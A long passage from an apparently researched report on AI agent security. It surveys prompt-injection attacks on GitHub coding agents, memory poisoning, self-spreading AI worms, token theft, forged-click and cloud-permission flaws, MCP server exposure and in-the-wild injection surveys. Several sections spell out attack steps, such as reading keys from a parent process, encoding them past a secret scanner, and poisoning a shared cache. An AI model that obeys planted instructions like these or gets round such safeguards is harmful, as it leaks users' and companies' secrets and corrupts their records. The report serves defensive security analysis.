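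Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, found that an outsider could steal such keys through Google's official component for running its Gemini coding agent. The attack worked as follows:

1. The outsider posts a comment that begins with the word that starts the agent.
2. The workflow pastes the comment into a prompt, under a warning that the text is untrusted. The agent's software adds further safety rules.
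3. The comment looks like a report of a login problem and includes "diagnostic" steps. It presents the secrets as information needed to solve the problem.
4. The agent can run only a short list of commands, and its software removes the keys from the settings each command receives. But the agent's own process still has the keys, and Linux makes a process's settings available as files. A permitted file-reading command can therefore reach them.
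5. The agent posts the output as a public comment, where the outsider reads it.

The attacker does not need a server, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen keys. Google has since fixed the flaw.

#### How JAW finds these paths

To find other vulnerable workflows, the researchers built a tool called JAW. It first checks whether an outsider's text can reach an agent. This is difficult because a workflow can combine several programming languages and use components from other projects, with conditions at each step. JAW connects the steps in a graph and collects the conditions on each route from a public event to an agent. A program called a solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and uses them to produce a test event that should start the agent.

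JAW next runs a copy of the workflow in a private project with fake secrets. It puts markers in the test event to track where the outsider's text appears in the context, how the software changes it and what warnings surround it. JAW also replaces the model's output with its own tool calls and records which ones the software allows. This shows what an attacker could do if the model cooperated fully.

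Finally, a language model writes an attack comment and plans the tool calls it should trigger. Before trying the comment on the agent, JAW checks that the software would allow those calls. An attempt scores 2/4 if the agent makes the first two of four planned calls, and JAW revises the attempts that got furthest. It counts credential theft as successful only if one of the fake secrets appears where an outsider could read it.

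JAW succeeded on all nine combinations of workflow and model tested, after an average of two to six attempts. Two general methods for writing jailbreaks succeeded only against a workflow without strong limits in its code. JAW failed in eight of the nine combinations when it lacked information about what starts the agent, because persuasive wording was not enough without knowledge of the software around the model.

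#### How many workflows, and what the maintainers did

The researchers collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 active GitHub projects. JAW found that 4,174 of them (3.7%) could be hijacked. Some of the collected workflows didn't contain an agent, so the rate among those that did must be higher. On n8n, a platform for connecting business applications, JAW found eight vulnerable templates out of 9,154. In one, a chat message could manipulate a database query, and in another, a Telegram message could run commands on the machine.

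The 4,174 workflows use 15 popular components between them, so many share the same flaw, and one repair may protect many projects. The researchers chose the secrets and permissions in their test copies, and some of the real projects may have had less to steal.

Some workflows let only a maintainer start the agent. An outsider may still be able to attack these workflows by hiding instructions in a part of a comment that GitHub does not display, or by editing the comment after the maintainer has approved it but before the agent reads it.

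Fendley and colleagues gave maintainers 45 days before publishing. They had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations by the time they wrote the paper, along with bounties from companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic. Of the eleven cases the paper lists in detail, three had earned a bounty, four had been acknowledged and four were marked only as reported.

One of the team, Aonan Guan, had already described attacks on three agents, including GitHub's own Copilot agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Copilot removed keys from the settings passed to commands, scanned output for secrets and blocked unapproved network connections. Guan got around these defences by reading the keys from the parent process, encoding them so that the scanner missed them, and having the agent save them to the project in the normal way.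 GitHub first called this a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid $500. In March 2026 it announced plans to limit which secrets each job receives and to restrict outgoing connections.

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which sells automated security testing, found similar problems in the public projects of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he explains that the software approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output because that is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says, but together they leak the secret.

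Stolen credentials can also give access to systems outside GitHub. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack in which researchers started with a public issue and gained Editor access to a Google Cloud project, which is enough to change most of what the project contains. They exploited a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools.

### Lasting presence through memory

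A prompt injection usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, but memory poisoning makes it last. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can save notes about a user, which their software adds to the context of future conversations. If a web page gets the assistant to save the attacker's instructions as a note, those instructions reappear in later conversations even if the user never visits the page again.

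Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware in September 2024. When the user had ChatGPT read a web page, the page planted instructions in its memory that made it leak data from later conversations. A month later, he planted an instruction for ChatGPT to keep fetching new ones from GitHub issues, which let him change what it did without attacking it again.

An attacker's instructions can also persist in an email, document or customer record that the assistant searches. Brodt and colleagues distinguish this from poisoned memory because the instructions return only when a question leads the assistant to retrieve that item. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in the text, as Aim's researchers did in EchoLeak. A company cleaning up after an attack can easily miss the planted text, because replacing the model or starting a new conversation does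 not remove it.

### Spread to other users and agents

An attack can spread when one assistant's output becomes another's input. Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024, spread this way between email assistants. A malicious email contained instructions for the assistant to copy those same instructions into the messages it wrote. The recipient's assistant stored the message and could pass the instructions on when it later retrieved that message to write a reply. In December 2025, Rehberger presented AgentHopper, which spread between coding agents through shared software projects.

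The second agent can also belong to the same company. OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues in its Codex project used two agent runs in sequence. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee's researchers got the first run to create a file that steered the second. Fu and colleagues also got a hijacked agent to leave instructions that affected a newly started agent.

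These demonstrations do not show that such a worm would spread far, because each step depends on another model following the instructions and sending them on. If each hijacked assistant writes to twenty people and one in fifty of their assistants obeys, each infection causes 0.4 new ones on average and the worm dies out. At one in ten, each infection causes two more and the worm grows. Requiring a person to approve every outgoing message would slow it considerably.

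### Corrupted advice and records

An attacker may prefer to change people's beliefs or a company's records rather than steal data. No data has to leave the company, so tools that look for leaks would not detect the attack. Access controls may not help either, because the assistant is supposed to write to those records.

In August 2025, Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to make Copilot add a backdoor (a hidden way for an attacker to get in) to a software project. Brodt and colleagues report that the change could pass human code review. Everyone who later installed the software would also install the backdoor, including people who had never used an AI agent. The crowdfunding recommendation in the Gemini tests worked similarly on a smaller scale, since the user would mistake it for Google's own advice.

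Records are easier to repair if the company keeps old versions and notices the change soon. People are likely to notice a deleted meeting when someone misses it, but a slightly wrong price might stay in a customer's record for months, and the assistant would keep using it in later replies.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues call these attacks "promptware" and compare them with malware. They describe the attacks using a kill chain, security specialists' term for the sequence of steps in an intrusion. Two of their cases show how the stages can combine.

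| Stage | Morris II | Rehberger's remote control of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | A received email | A web page |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | Role-play | Instructions that override the developer's |
| Reconnaissance | None | None |
| Persistence | The email stays in the mailbox | A note in ChatGPT's memory |
| Command and control | None | ChatGPT fetches new orders from GitHub |
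| Lateral movement | The email copies itself to other users | None |
| Action on the objective | Stolen data and spam | Stolen data |

A product can be vulnerable at the first stage of an attack and still offer the attacker very little. Most of the chain would fail against an assistant with no memory, no other agents to contact and no powerful tools. The paper also reports that attacks have grown more complex. None of its three cases from 2023 went through four or more stages, compared with seven of twelve in 2024 and fifteen of twenty-one in 2025 and early 2026.

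That trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the counts partly reflect what researchers chose to try and which features vendors had added. The definitions also make some attacks seem longer. The paper counts four stages in EchoLeak, including "persistence" because the email stayed in the inbox. It also reports inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages, with at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in a table.

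The comparison with malware has limits. A conventional program usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same system, but a model may follow planted instructions once and ignore them the next time. Conventional privilege escalation gives the attacker new access rights, whereas jailbreaking only gets the model to use rights it already has. An attacker may not need to jailbreak the model for a routine action, such as creating a calendar event.

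No case in the paper covers all seven stages, and the longest cover five. Only one includes reconnaissance, in which the planted text has the model examine the system and decide what to do next. The attacker maintains remote control through the model itself in only two cases. In several others, including the attack on Devin, the attacker uses the model to get in and then relies on ordinary malware for remote control.

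## How much of the danger comes from ordinary failures of software and access?

Some security specialists think AI security is mostly a new name for application security, the established work of finding and fixing exploitable flaws in software. In *Everyone Says AI Is Insecure, So I Measured It*, Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 (writing as christiaanb33k, 2026) argues that many supposed AI risks are "old security problems wearing new language". He considers this good news, because engineers already know how to deal with insecure defaults, injection flaws and misconfigured access controls.

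We can test this view by imagining a model that never follows a stranger's instructions. EchoLeak would fail against a product built on that model, because the attack depended on Copilot following instructions in an email. The attacks in the next three cases would still work.

### The Drift token theft

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales, owned by the software company Salesloft. Many businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, a string of characters that one service sends to another instead of a password. Anyone who copies such a token can usually use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

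From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They counted the customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a company's records, then exported them in bulk. Afterwards they searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. They deleted their query jobs to hide the theft, but Salesforce's logs survived.

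Google's report says only that the thieves took data from "numerous" companies. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI* quotes Austin Larsen, who co-wrote the report, as saying that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted". Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Larsen's colleague Tyler McLellan explained that the theft reached so many companies because a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation that had connected Drift.

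Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, which stopped the theft. Eight days later, Google warned that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts, so it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

The break-in had started months earlier. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account.

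Nobody had to trick Drift's model, and a break-in at an accounting software supplier with the same tokens could have caused the same losses. But AI assistants add to this risk because they need access to a company's records to be useful. If the sales assistant's vendor stores a permanent key to each client's customer database, one break-in at the vendor exposes all its clients, however well the model handles hostile enquiries.

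### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude read and act on websites where the user is signed in. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, so another extension could run a script there and give Claude instructions. Researchers called the flaw ClaudeBleed.

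Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another security company, Manifold Security, had found that a rogue extension could still start those tasks. Three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

A click on a particular button on claude.ai makes Anthropic's extension open a side panel with the prompt for one of nine tasks. The button specifies which task. Browsers label each click to show whether it came from a person or a script, but the extension doesn't check the label. A rogue extension that can run scripts on claude.ai can therefore create the button, choose a task and fake the click.

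By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold rated the severity in this case at 7.7 out of 10. If the user has chosen "Act without asking", the task runs immediately, and Manifold rated the severity at 9.6. Manifold's demonstration started a task, but The Hacker News does not describe how the rogue extension would then collect what Claude had read.

Manifold's label for the attack, indirect prompt injection, fits poorly because the attacker writes no instructions and can only choose among Anthropic's own prompts. The attack worked with all three Claude models that Manifold tried. A single line of code that rejects scripted clicks would stop it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that Anthropic's May fix changed what another extension could request without changing which extensions could make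 requests.

Manifold also found that the side panel reads its permission setting from its own web address, so a particular address opens the panel with all approval checks off. Only Anthropic's extension can currently create that address, but another bug could let an attacker create it too, and the forged click would then need no approval.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and remained open "pending a complete fix". It did not treat the second problem as a flaw, because the extension uses that address only for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. The Hacker News examined the code of the version released on 7 July, eight versions after the one Manifold had reported, and found both problems still there. Anthropic had released no patch by 14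 July.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups this finding with three other attacks on agents that month and argues that all four share one flaw. All four show the danger of giving a model access to private accounts. But a programmer can completely fix the forged click, while nobody yet knows how to completely stop a model from following planted instructions.

### Over-powerful identities in Google Vertex AI

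Vertex AI is a Google cloud service on which companies build and run AI systems. The service needs its own identity and permissions to fetch files or write logs, so Google automatically creates identities called service agents. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026), who work for the security vendor XM Cyber, describe two ways for a user with few permissions to take over a service agent that has many. Both attacks require an account inside the company's cloud project, so the likely attacker is a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen login.

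The first attack targets Agent Engine, which runs agents that developers upload. An attacker with permission to update an agent hides malicious code in one of its tools, such as the currency converter the researchers used. When someone's question makes the agent use the tool, the code requests the service agent's access token from an internal Google address. The attacker can then read all the project's chat sessions, the agents' saved memories and files in the project's storage.

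The second attack targets Ray, a software library that spreads computing work across many machines, and does not involve a model. Google's Viewer role is supposed to let people look at a project without changing it, but Google's web console showed Viewers a link that opened a command line on the main Ray machine with full administrator rights. From there, an attacker could take a second service agent's token and use it to read and alter stored data, though limits on the token prevented the researchers from using it to manage other identities.

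Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team. That description is more reasonable for the first attack, since anyone allowed to replace an agent's code can expect to run code as that agent. It is hard to defend for the second, because a read-only role should never give administrator rights over a machine.

Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team later showed that an attacker could also exploit Agent Engine's broad default permissions through a compromised agent. Google has since clarified its documentation. According to Abinaya at Cyber Security News, it now recommends that customers replace the default identity with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. This follows the principle of least privilege, but customers have to set it up themselves.

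### What MCP servers expose

Beek supports his argument with a study of MCP servers. He searched GitHub for projects whose code imports the MCP software kit and excluded those that would not start. He then extracted the schema of each tool in the remaining projects, which is the formal description of the values the tool accepts. He classified the tools by what they could do, regardless of whether they contained a known flaw, and ranked the servers by the abilities they combined.

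File access and web requests were moderately common. Database queries were less common, and tools that run commands or scripts were rare. Beek reported these frequencies without percentages or a count of the servers, so readers cannot tell how rare the command and script tools were.

He concludes that the main danger comes from combinations of capabilities. For example, a server that can fetch web pages and write files could let an attacker plant content on the machine. He also rates tools by how tightly their schemas restrict input, so a tool that accepts any web address or file path is high risk, while one that accepts only options from a fixed list is low risk. Rapid7, which published a summary of the study, recommends checking schemas before worrying about prompts.

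The rarity of command tools does not show that existing defences work well, although Beek suggests it does. He counted what servers were built to do, and a server with no command tool needs no defence against misuse of one. He also excluded projects that would not start, which may have skewed his sample. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repair and run servers from many public sources. Even among projects with complete set-up files and instructions, only 19.6% ran without changes. After repairs, they had 37,288 distinct servers they could interact with, and 37.6% of the tools on these had powerful abilities, such as running commands, changing files and sending data out.

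In *Exposed by Design*, the independent researcher Padilla (2026) looked instead at servers already running on the public internet. He confirmed 640 of them in July 2026 and tested 414 by sending requests and observing the responses. He found 68 flaws worth reporting, including SQL injection and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Both types of flaw are much older than language models, which supports Beek's view.

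Padilla also found 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, so command tools may be more common than Beek's ranking suggests, although a few servers could account for many of the 687. Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, but this overstates the danger if some used another kind of key or offered only public information. The evidence for one request forgery was a delay of 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. That suggests the server tried to reach the forbidden address, but doesn't show that an attacker could have obtained anything from it.

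Padilla argues that MCP also creates weaknesses with no equivalent in web security. Tool poisoning is a convincing example, because the attack consists of a description that a model reads. He also found servers where an attacker could reach forbidden files by altering the marker that requests the next page of results. This example is less convincing because, although the marker is part of MCP, trusting a file path from an untrusted source is an old mistake.

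Coding agents may also add ordinary flaws to the software they write. The security firm Tenzai tested five agents, including Claude Code and Codex. According to The Hacker News, the agents generally avoided SQL injection but often failed to check whether a user had permission to make a request. None added a limit on repeated login attempts.

### Damage without an outside attacker

An agent can also cause damage when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a salesperson asks the assistant to remove duplicate customers, and it deletes one of two real customers who share a name. The tool worked, the assistant had permission to delete, and the request was legitimate. A model that was perfect in the earlier sense, and so never obeyed strangers, could still make this mistake.

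Ordinary scripts delete the wrong data too, and the same precautions help in both cases. The company can keep backups, limit how many records the assistant may change at once and hold deleted records for a month before erasing them. But a trial run is less reliable for an assistant than for a script, because the assistant may handle the trial correctly and then choose differently on the real records.

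Agents can also copy secrets into their output by accident. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tested whether MCP tools return data that they should not expose. The researchers planted recognisable values in settings, files and tool inputs, called the tools without trying to damage anything, and checked whether the values appeared in output that a model would see. They ran servers from 33 projects and found 60 such cases across 12 of the projects.

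Some of these cases may be harmless, since a tool for reading files is supposed to return their contents. But developers often store passwords and keys in settings, and a tool that fails may include those settings in its error message. The secret then enters the model's context, and the model may repeat it in a customer email or a public bug report. The developer can prevent this by removing secrets from the tool's output before it reaches the model, which is safer than telling the model to keep them confidential.

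In 2026, AI laboratories also disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' real systems during tests, although no outsider had directed them to.

### Which familiar controls still work

Controls that do not depend on the model's judgement work the same way in AI systems as in other software. If the sales assistant's key opens only one customer record, a hijacked model cannot use it to open another. Short-lived tokens would have given the Drift thieves less time, and narrower permissions would have reduced what the Vertex AI attackers could read. Rapid7 also recommends dividing networks into separate zones, so that a compromised tool cannot reach everything else.

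Other controls need changes because a model now makes decisions that a programmer or an employee used to make.

| Control | Why the usual form falls short | Adaptation for the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Checking input | A valid customer number may belong to the wrong customer | The lookup tool accepts only the customer whose identity the company has confirmed |
| Logging | A record of the database query does not explain why the model made it | The log also identifies the email or form that was in the context |
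| Human approval | The user may approve a vague summary, or a script may fake the click | The screen shows the exact data and recipient, and the software verifies the click |
| Testing before release | A model can pass once and fail on the next attempt | Testers repeat each attack many times |

If an assistant follows a particular planted instruction an average of once in 100 attempts, a single test has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Assuming the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends the instruction 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

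Automated security scanners for MCP servers are also not yet reliable. An and colleagues ran eight of them, and 96.89% of the servers were flagged as risky by at least one. In a sample of alerts that the researchers checked by hand, on average fewer than half were correct. The scanners found only 24.17% of the cases in a test set built from ten known vulnerabilities.

Some controls fail because they were designed for software that does only what its code specifies, or for systems in which a person makes each decision. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading data on another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a browser agent gets around this protection because it can act on every site where the user has signed in. A hostile page could contain instructions to copy text from the user's email, and the agent could follow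 them without any script on one site reading data from the other.

Login alerts fail in a similar way. They warn a company when someone signs in from an unusual place or device, but an attacker who controls the user's agent never has to sign in, so the company sees only a legitimate account doing things that look normal.

Detection tools that look for malicious code find little when an attack consists of ordinary language or a misleading screen. LayerX showed this in an earlier attack on Claude for Chrome. According to CyberScoop, the researchers removed the interface's labels for sensitive information, then asked Claude to share files with an outside server. Miggo, the security company that demonstrated the calendar attack on Gemini, argues that vulnerabilities "now live in language, context, and AI behavior at runtime". Miggo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the LayerX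 attack supports it.

### How far the argument holds

Records of break-ins support the application-security view. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. He attributes the vast majority of breaches to basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". According to the full report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the most common ways into companies' cloud systems were deceptive phone calls (23%), compromised suppliers (17%) and stolen credentials (16%). A company with a limited budget should therefore secure its suppliers' tokens and its employees' accounts before buying a specialised AI filter.

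These figures cover 2025, when fewer companies had given agents access to their systems, and include only break-ins that someone noticed and asked Mandiant to investigate. They are weak evidence of how often attackers will use prompt injection once agents are common.

The argument is also stronger on limiting damage than on preventing attacks. Ordinary engineering can fix the forged click, narrow the Vertex AI permissions and close the routes a hijacked assistant could use to send data out, but it cannot yet guarantee that the assistant will ignore a stranger's instructions. Rapid7 itself expects many companies to release insecure AI products anyway, and expects that security teams will have to rely partly on "best effort" defences against prompt injection. Even with every known software flaw fixed and every permission set correctly, a stranger might persuade the sales assistant to quote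 a false price, because quoting prices is part of its job.

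## Are attackers using these weaknesses outside research?

People outside research plant instructions for AI systems, and criminals attack the servers that run them. There is much less public evidence that a planted instruction has worked on a real victim. Security companies often describe all of this as happening "in the wild", a phrase that can refer to a theft or to a web page with planted instructions that no assistant ever read. Sorting the evidence into four grades separates these cases.

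| Grade | What the evidence has to show | With the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Researchers made the attack work in a test | A tester's form message makes it open the wrong record |
| Attempt in the wild | Someone other than a tester set up or sent the attack | A real enquiry contains instructions for the assistant |
| Successful compromise | The attack gave that person access or control | The assistant obeys and sends out a customer's prices |
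| Measured loss | Someone has put a figure on the harm | The company counts the orders it lost |

EchoLeak, the calendar attacks on Gemini, both attacks on Rovo and the theft of keys through GitHub comments were all demonstrations by researchers. They prove that the flaws were real, but not that anyone else used them. The Drift thieves did compromise many companies, but they did not need to trick Drift's model.

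### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Attempted attacks are easiest to find on the public web, because anyone can search an archive of it. For a blog post in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the early matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Gemini then judged whether each match fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

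Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, promotion of a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few instructions aimed at stealing data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. Other pages told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work.

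In a survey of web pages, Google found that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't say how many pages contained them, so the increase may be small in absolute terms. It examined the pages but not the agents that read them, so the survey is evidence only of attempted attacks. AI News (2026) nevertheless reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

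Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and also used two services that scan the internet for servers. After checking 31,206 matches, they kept 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, about one address in 124,000 contained an injection.

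| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it output junk | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material out of AI systems | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the system's task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Some injections count towards more than one purpose. Of the thirteen aimed at data theft, nine were written to extract the system's standing instructions and four to extract other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but some of it may be site owners defending themselves against scrapers. For example, an owner can spoil the data a scraper collects by telling it to return random numbers. About 80% of all the injections came from the site's own operator.

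A search for known phrases will miss careful attackers. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI and read like a request to a colleague, so a page written the same way would probably not match any of the 3,963 phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login. The low count of data-theft attempts is therefore good evidence only about crude attacks.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source models such as GPT. The rate was highest when software had reduced the page to plain text, because that removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers.

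A low success rate could reflect failed runs as well as resistance by the model. When the researchers supplied the full server response, 25.8% of runs ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models only had to write a summary, so a successful injection did something like make the model answer in German. An agent with tools might do more harm, and it might follow injections more or less often.

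#### A scam that targeted an AI reviewer

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering, published a survey in March 2026 with twelve examples. The most convincing criminal case was a page advertising "military glasses" with a false discount and fake customer comments. It contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve the page. Whoever built it hid the text in many ways, including zero-size letters, and labelled the layers in the code. A scammer had an obvious reason to do this, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

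Other pages contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation or buy running shoes. Unit 42 reported no payments. The hidden text on the shoe page mentions a test, which may be a pretext or a sign that the page was itself an experiment.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection. Its examples support this conclusion for attempted attacks. Its percentages are less useful, because it doesn't give the total number of pages and reports one category as 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in a chart. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint, also a security vendor, adds ten more web pages. Forcepoint found them by searching for phrases like those used in the other surveys, so it probably missed the same kinds of attack.

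### Malicious skills and MCP servers

An attacker can also publish a poisoned skill or MCP server and wait for developers to install it. Between July and October 2026, the vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components from npm and PyPI, the main JavaScript and Python package registries, and from collections of MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions planted in a tool's description) in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills.

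Those are shares of the components that Ox had marked as suspicious. If Ox had examined 10,000 skills and flagged 200, then 26% of the flagged skills would be 52, or about 0.5% of the total. The magazine doesn't report how many components Ox flagged in each group, so readers can't calculate the share of all components examined.

Ox found code that runs during installation, a common trick in malicious packages, in 16% of flagged MCP servers and in none of the flagged skills. A scanner that looks only for such code would miss all of those skills. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills, though some skills have a good reason to send data, such as filing a report with an outside service.

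A popular precaution is to compare a new version of a component with an older, clean one. Ox found that 82% of malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it saw, so there was no clean version to compare them with. A separate 67% figure is for servers that run on the publisher's own machines, where customers cannot check which code is running.

Snyk, another vendor, examined 3,984 skills from a marketplace called ClawHub and confirmed through human review that 76 of them (1.9%) contained malicious instructions. It also found that 534 (13.4%) had at least one problem it rated critical, so a headline figure that counts critical problems will be about seven times as large as one that counts only confirmed malicious skills.

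Human review matters here because the scanners often have to interpret ordinary language. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from skills, used a scanner that relies partly on language models to judge the text. Such scanners can raise many false alarms, as An and colleagues found with MCP servers.

A malicious skill on a public marketplace is an attempted attack outside research. It becomes a compromise only if someone installs it and an agent follows its instructions, which neither vendor's figures measure.

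### A planted file on a customer's machine

In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding malicious instructions in a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like engineering notes and was named AGENTS.md, the name many coding agents look for when they read a project's instructions. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the instructions were for the agent to install a malicious npm package and send out session tokens, which let whoever holds them use an account without logging in.

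Forever Security reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code. The company says a website can make a browser save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, and a coding agent started in that folder will treat the file as the user's instructions. The vendors have no single bug to patch, because the browser and the agent both behave as designed. Forever Security advises people not to start an agent there.

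Forever Security could not establish the most important step, how the file arrived, and only assumed that it came from a compromised website. The user might instead have knowingly downloaded it as part of someone else's project. If so, the danger would be closer to that of any hostile download.

It is also unclear how far the attack got. TechRadar writes that the researchers saw it "play out" and stopped it before it did any meaningful damage, but gives no record of the customer's agent reading the file or running a command. The successful runs it describes were the researchers' own demonstrations that the attack could work. On this evidence, the file was an attempted attack outside research. Logs of the customer's agent opening the file and then contacting the attacker would confirm a successful compromise.

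### Attacks on the servers that run AI

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, wanted to see what attackers do when no researcher is directing them. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of honeypots, decoy systems that hold nothing valuable and record everything visitors do. The decoys imitated model servers, agents, MCP servers and the gateways that pass requests to AI providers. Zenity spread them across several cloud companies and regions to distinguish general scanning from targeted attacks. The decoys had to look real and be easy to attack, but an intruder couldn't be able to use them to harm anyone else.

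Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the decoys. Many targeted LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that holds a company's keys for its AI providers. One flaw, CVE-2026-40217, let an attacker run code on the gateway. Over six weeks, eight internet addresses sent nearly 600 requests targeting this flaw, starting with simple probes and progressing to attempts to run system commands. Another campaign made almost 3,000 attempts to get the gateway to connect to the attacker's server and send its keys there.

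Accounts differ on how quickly this began. Zenity Labs reports that attackers exploited some flaws, including LiteLLM flaws, within a day of publication. *Proof Over Prediction* reports the first attempts to exploit CVE-2026-40217 within five days of its disclosure on 10 April. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts on the day the patch came out. The accounts may start from different events, but even five days is little time for a large company to install an update.

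Some intruders wanted the computing capacity, because running a capable model is expensive and an open server lets strangers use one at the owner's expense. One group had run out of paid credit with its usual provider and used a decoy as a backup for a system of five agents. Another intruder connected Strix, an autonomous tool for finding security flaws, to a decoy and directed Strix at a French online shop. The intruder instructed it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Zenity does not report whether the shop was breached.

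The LiteLLM flaws are conventional software flaws, and an attacker could exploit them even if the model never followed instructions in untrusted text. In the theft of computing capacity, the model does its normal work for an unauthorized user. None of this is prompt injection, and a company can prevent much of it by requiring a login, restricting outgoing connections and installing updates quickly.

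Zenity found that attackers seek out AI servers and will use the ones they can reach. Intruders gained the use of some of its decoys, but Zenity had left those open on purpose, so its counts do not show how many real companies lost control of a server. The US cybersecurity agency CISA provides some independent evidence of real attacks, as it lists other LiteLLM flaws as exploited.

Zenity argues that laboratory work cannot show what attackers do, and its decoys do show this for servers on the open internet. They are less suited to detecting attacks like EchoLeak, which need an employee with a mailbox and an assistant that searches it. The main findings include no prompt injection, but an attacker planning to send a malicious email would have had little reason to visit the decoys.

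### The Cline compromise

The strongest case of a compromise involving prompt injection is an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a GitHub workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could put text into Claude's context by opening an issue.

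The workflow could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published a new version every night. A cache stores files for later jobs to reuse. An attacker could write an issue title that made Claude run a command, then fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files. The attacker could then replace them with altered files. The nightly workflow would load these and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

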